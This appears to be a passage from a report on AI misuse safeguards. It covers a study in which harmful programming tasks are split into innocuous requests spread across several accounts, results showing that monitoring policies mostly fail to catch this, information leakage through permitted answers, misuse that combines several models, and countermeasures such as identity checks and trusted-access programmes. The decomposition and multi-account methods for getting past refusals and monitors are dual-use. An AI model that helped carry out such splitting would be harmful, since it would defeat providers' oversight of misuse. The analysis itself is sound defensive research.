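To test actual monitors, the researchers wrote 500 synthetic programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose and ran them only in an isolated environment. They used nine to develop the procedure and screened the other 491. A task qualified if commercial models refused it when asked directly, a smaller model that doesn't refuse requests couldn't do it alone, and separate, permitted requests produced working parts that fitted together. Of these tasks, 262 qualified. The researchers kept the 91 for which every step had at least ten matched requests, meaning harmless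 requests whose answers passed the same software tests as the answers the attacker received.

Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated ones. The ten policies included one with no defence, eight that a provider could deploy in principle, and one privileged policy that was given the exact step each request supplied. The researchers set thresholds on one group of tasks, then scored the policies on 21 other tasks and on 23 tasks from families new to the monitors. The table shows six of the ten policies.

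| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Matched requests blocked | Attacks that succeed, new families | Matched requests blocked, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests, checked by a judge model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge model with descriptions of the protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
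| Exact record of the steps released to anyone | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

None of the ten policies both stopped attacks and stayed within the limits. On the main test, the best policy within the limits was the running summary, an adaptation of Chen and colleagues' sequential monitor. It blocked 0.65% of the attackers' requests and 0.64% of the matched requests, so it was hardly better than blocking at random. With about four requests per task, random blocking at that rate would let 97.5% of attacks through, almost exactly the share the researchers measured.

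The deployable monitors had some handicaps that a real provider could avoid. The four that relied on a language model used a small one with 2 billion parameters and read only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched requests opened with long background passages, so the monitors almost never reached the part that asked for something. When the researchers removed the passages, the monitors still could not distinguish attack steps from matched requests, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.54, which is close to guessing. A larger model might do better on the new families, but it would still need a clue that the researchers deliberately removed from these tests.

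The privileged policy is stronger evidence because it always correctly identifies what a request provides. It keeps one record of everything released across all accounts. Once unconnected users have together received all but one of a task's steps, it refuses the last step to everyone. This stops every attack, but it also refuses nearly a quarter of the harmless users who want the same things. When each account had its own record instead, no harmless user was affected, but every attacker who used fresh accounts succeeded.

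Whether a 25% refusal rate is acceptable depends on which users it affects. In one of the simulations, matched requests made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic, so refusing a quarter of them would affect about 0.016% of all harmless requests. That is less than a third of the overall refusal rate of Anthropic's production classifiers. The provider with 10 million daily exchanges would refuse about 1,550 of some 6,100 requests a day from people doing related work. The simulated share is not an estimate for real services, and no provider has an exact record of which steps matter. Even so, a provider willing to inconvenience one group of users heavily could sometimes get strong protection while refusing few harmless requests overall.

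### Tasks outside the result

The proof does not apply to tasks with a step that is rare or suspicious in itself. Sun and colleagues excluded any request that a monitor could reject on sight and kept only tasks whose steps had many harmless counterparts. Some biological weapons projects may need a step that only a few laboratories have reason to ask about, while others may consist entirely of common techniques. All the tasks in the test concern programming, so it provides no evidence on how many projects fall into each group.

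The success rates also cover only tasks selected because they could be split successfully. Nearly half of the 491 screened tasks failed even with no defence, because some parts did not work or did not fit together. The attacker in the proof also always keeps the accounts apart, which is hard to do over a long project, as the exposure of the chikungunya platform shows.

### Information leaking through permitted answers

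So far, each answer has been a complete part that the attacker either has or lacks. Knowledge can also leak gradually. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much a set of permitted answers helps someone answer a forbidden question. If the attacker gives the correct answer a probability of $p_0$ beforehand and $p_1$ afterwards, the leakage is

$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

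With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores about 2. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. In tests on biology and chemistry questions, permitted answers generally leaked more information than a standard jailbreak method obtained.

Glukhov and colleagues then ask how a provider could guarantee a limit on leakage. If the expected leakage from each answer is at most $\varepsilon$, and the answers are suitably independent, then $k$ answers leak at most $k\varepsilon$. To keep the total below 0.5 over ten answers, the provider must keep the expected leakage from each below 0.05. One way is to withhold answers at random. If the most revealing answer could leak 0.5, the model can answer such questions only one time in ten, for honest users as well as attackers. For 1,000 answers, that falls to one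 time in a thousand.

The guarantee therefore requires the provider to know how many questions one attacker can ask, and a provider that can't link accounts doesn't know this. Glukhov and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any such guarantee restricts what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with an attacker's. They compare this with data privacy, where removing names from records failed because people could combine the remaining details, and researchers began limiting the total leakage instead.

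These guarantees are for the worst case, in which the most capable attacker asks the most revealing questions, so a typical attacker would learn less. The worst case is also very hard to calculate for a real model. The theory is more useful for showing the direction of the trade-offs than for setting a refusal rate.

### Work done with other models

Even a provider that could link every account on its own service would see only part of some projects. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people could produce harmful material at much higher rates by combining a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that does not than by using either model alone. The capable model's provider may see only difficult, harmless questions. If the weaker model has open weights and runs on the attacker's own computer, no company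 has a record of the rest of the project.

Testing has the same problem as monitoring. Red-teaming one model alone will miss harm that appears only when models are combined, so Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations too. Refusals also achieve less, because if a rival's model will supply the missing step just as well, the main effect of refusing is that the provider loses a customer. The case for strict safeguards is strongest where the protected model can do something that no freely available model can.

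### Identity checks

A provider can solve the two-worlds problem only by getting information from outside the traffic or by limiting what people can do with the answers. The most obvious source of such information is proof of identity. If each person can have only one verified account, an attacker working alone has to send every step from that account, and a stateful monitor can examine the steps together. Identity checks also help harmless users because they make unfamiliar accounts recognisable.

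Identity checks don't help much against a group. Four people with genuine passports can each ask for one step of a harmful task and combine the answers, and the provider cannot see who shares answers with whom. But recruiting three accomplices is harder and riskier than registering three email addresses.

Identity checks burden everyone who has to complete them. Some people may lack suitable documents or have good reason not to give them to an AI company, such as living under a government that monitors dissent. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* points out that many simple queries do not need identity checks, and that the checks may reduce usability and access. Some users may move to another service, and if its safeguards are weaker, the checks may reduce misuse on one company's platform without reducing it overall.

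### Trusted access for security work

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore ask for more proof from people who want more sensitive help. In a trusted-access programme, the provider relaxes some safeguards for vetted customers and keeps them strict for everyone else. In the earlier formula, this reduces the number of harmless requests that a block would stop. If 95% of the harmless requests for a dangerous step come from vetted customers, blocking that step for everyone else stops 5% of the harmless requests instead of all of them.

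Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
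| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. The US government helps review applications for the highest level. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, and some uses, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level.

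Vetted accounts are attractive to thieves, so the programme also regulates how customers protect them. Customers must use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest level bans long-lived keys and requires phishing-resistant authentication. With shorter-lived keys, the ShinyHunters affiliate might not have been able to use a stolen one for three weeks. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic.

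OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company launched it in February with automated identity checks and later added higher levels for people who provide further proof that they are defenders. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through government ID and know-your-customer checks. Since 1 September 2026, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential protected by a physical device. Those without one can still use ChatGPT but go back to standard model access. OpenAI makes the answers and assurances in an organisation's application part of the contract.

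The burden is heaviest for independent researchers and small firms. An independent researcher, however skilled, cannot get Anthropic's Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and recent evidence of its work. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still encounter refusals and blocks on permitted work.

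Customers in the programme must normally let Anthropic retain their data, which lets investigators review it if a vetted user turns out to be an attacker. But organisations exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work with zero data retention, which leaves investigators with less evidence where the safeguards are weakest.

### Trusted access for biology

In biology, the companies admit fewer people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* said in August 2026 that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to the weaker Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. This is close to the proof's simplest strategy, which is to block a necessary step for everybody, except that legitimate users still get an answer from a weaker model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic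 reopens biology on its top model* reported that a safety margin still blocked some low-risk questions.

In September, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with safeguards adapted to security and life-science work, is open only to trusted-access customers. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company is working with the US government on a life-sciences access programme and has enrolled the first participants. The programme is invite-only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a vendor's guide, so most biologists still use a less capable model.

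OpenAI has a broader trusted-access programme for its mainline models and a narrower one for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life-science research. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of the broader programme, which is for organisations. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and describe research that fits their institution's mission. If accepted, they may use the access only for the approved activities.

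The terms also cover the case of a dishonest employee at an honest organisation. They refer to whistleblowing channels, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The customer must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. False information in the application is a material breach of contract, and most customers must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone violates the terms when using the access.

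A large pharmaceutical company already has lawyers and security staff who can handle all this, but a six-person university laboratory may not, and a researcher without an institution cannot join the programme. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits eligibility for the model to organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements and, through a separate plan, academic laboratories at American universities. OpenAI warns in *Request access* that it may not be able to admit every applicant for now. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

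Vetting also gives only indirect evidence about misuse. It shows that an applicant has a plausible reason to ask about viruses, but a state weapons programme with a civilian front would have one too. The chikungunya case raised concern because the work was to take place at a military institute. Vetting adds much more information when reviewers can check details like that, which no prompt contains, than when they only confirm that the institution exists.

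### Costs for new accounts and sharing between providers

Sun and colleagues suggest making new identities harder or more expensive to create. Charging money alone is a poor deterrent, because an attacker may need only a few accounts to split up a task. A hypothetical $50 deposit would require $200 from an attacker using four accounts, but $50 million in total from a million honest new users. That would exclude some students and people in poorer countries but hardly hinder a criminal group.

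A provider could withhold its most sensitive capabilities from new accounts until they have several months of ordinary use. Patient attackers could prepare accounts in advance, but the operator in the chikungunya case would have found it harder to return within days of a ban. New customers with urgent, legitimate needs would also have to wait or apply for trusted access. Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could in principle let someone prove they are a distinct, verified person without telling the provider who they are. This would make identity checks less intrusive, but it would also make it harder to report a serious case to the police.

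Providers can also share information about attackers. If one company bans an attacker and passes on the payment details or identity documents, another can recognise the same person, and investigators from both can compare what they saw. Anthropic informed the affected AI companies after its chikungunya investigation. Information about a confirmed case usually arrives too late to stop the first project, but it can make the next one harder.

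Sharing identifiers as soon as an account is flagged would catch more attackers, but most of the people on the shared list would be innocent. A researcher wrongly flagged at one provider could lose access to all of them, without knowing which company made the mistake or where to appeal. Providers would also have to disclose confidential customer information to competitors. A sensible compromise would be to share identifiers only after a human investigation, let people challenge the result, and delete the records after a fixed time.

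### Control over where the answers go

The attack in the proof works because the attacker can collect all the answers and combine them. A provider can sometimes prevent this, as in Anthropic's rules for security firms that serve clients. Under what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's own staff operate the model and review the results. The client cannot prompt the model and receives only the finished work, not the raw output. Products that let customers prompt the model with the relaxed safeguards are not yet eligible. This arrangement makes the firm responsible for knowing who receives the answers, which the provider could not find out alone.

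Providers have more ways to apply such controls to agents. A provider could let an agent test exploits only in a sandbox or on systems the customer has proved it owns, and have the agent return a report on the flaw instead of working exploit code. An attacker who collected these reports through ten accounts would have less to assemble. But defenders often need the code to confirm that a fix works, and a penetration tester may be unable to move a client's systems into someone else's sandbox.

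For biological and chemical weapons, the last useful control may lie outside AI companies. Someone who has assembled a procedure from permitted answers still needs materials and equipment, so the companies that sell controlled chemicals or synthetic DNA can check the buyer and the order. This check works regardless of how many accounts the buyer used, which company's model they used, or whether they used one at all. It adds paperwork and delays for legitimate laboratories, and it can fail if a buyer spreads orders across suppliers that do not share information. Software attacks have no comparable checkpoint, because an attacker with finished code can usually run it without buying anything that would attract attention.
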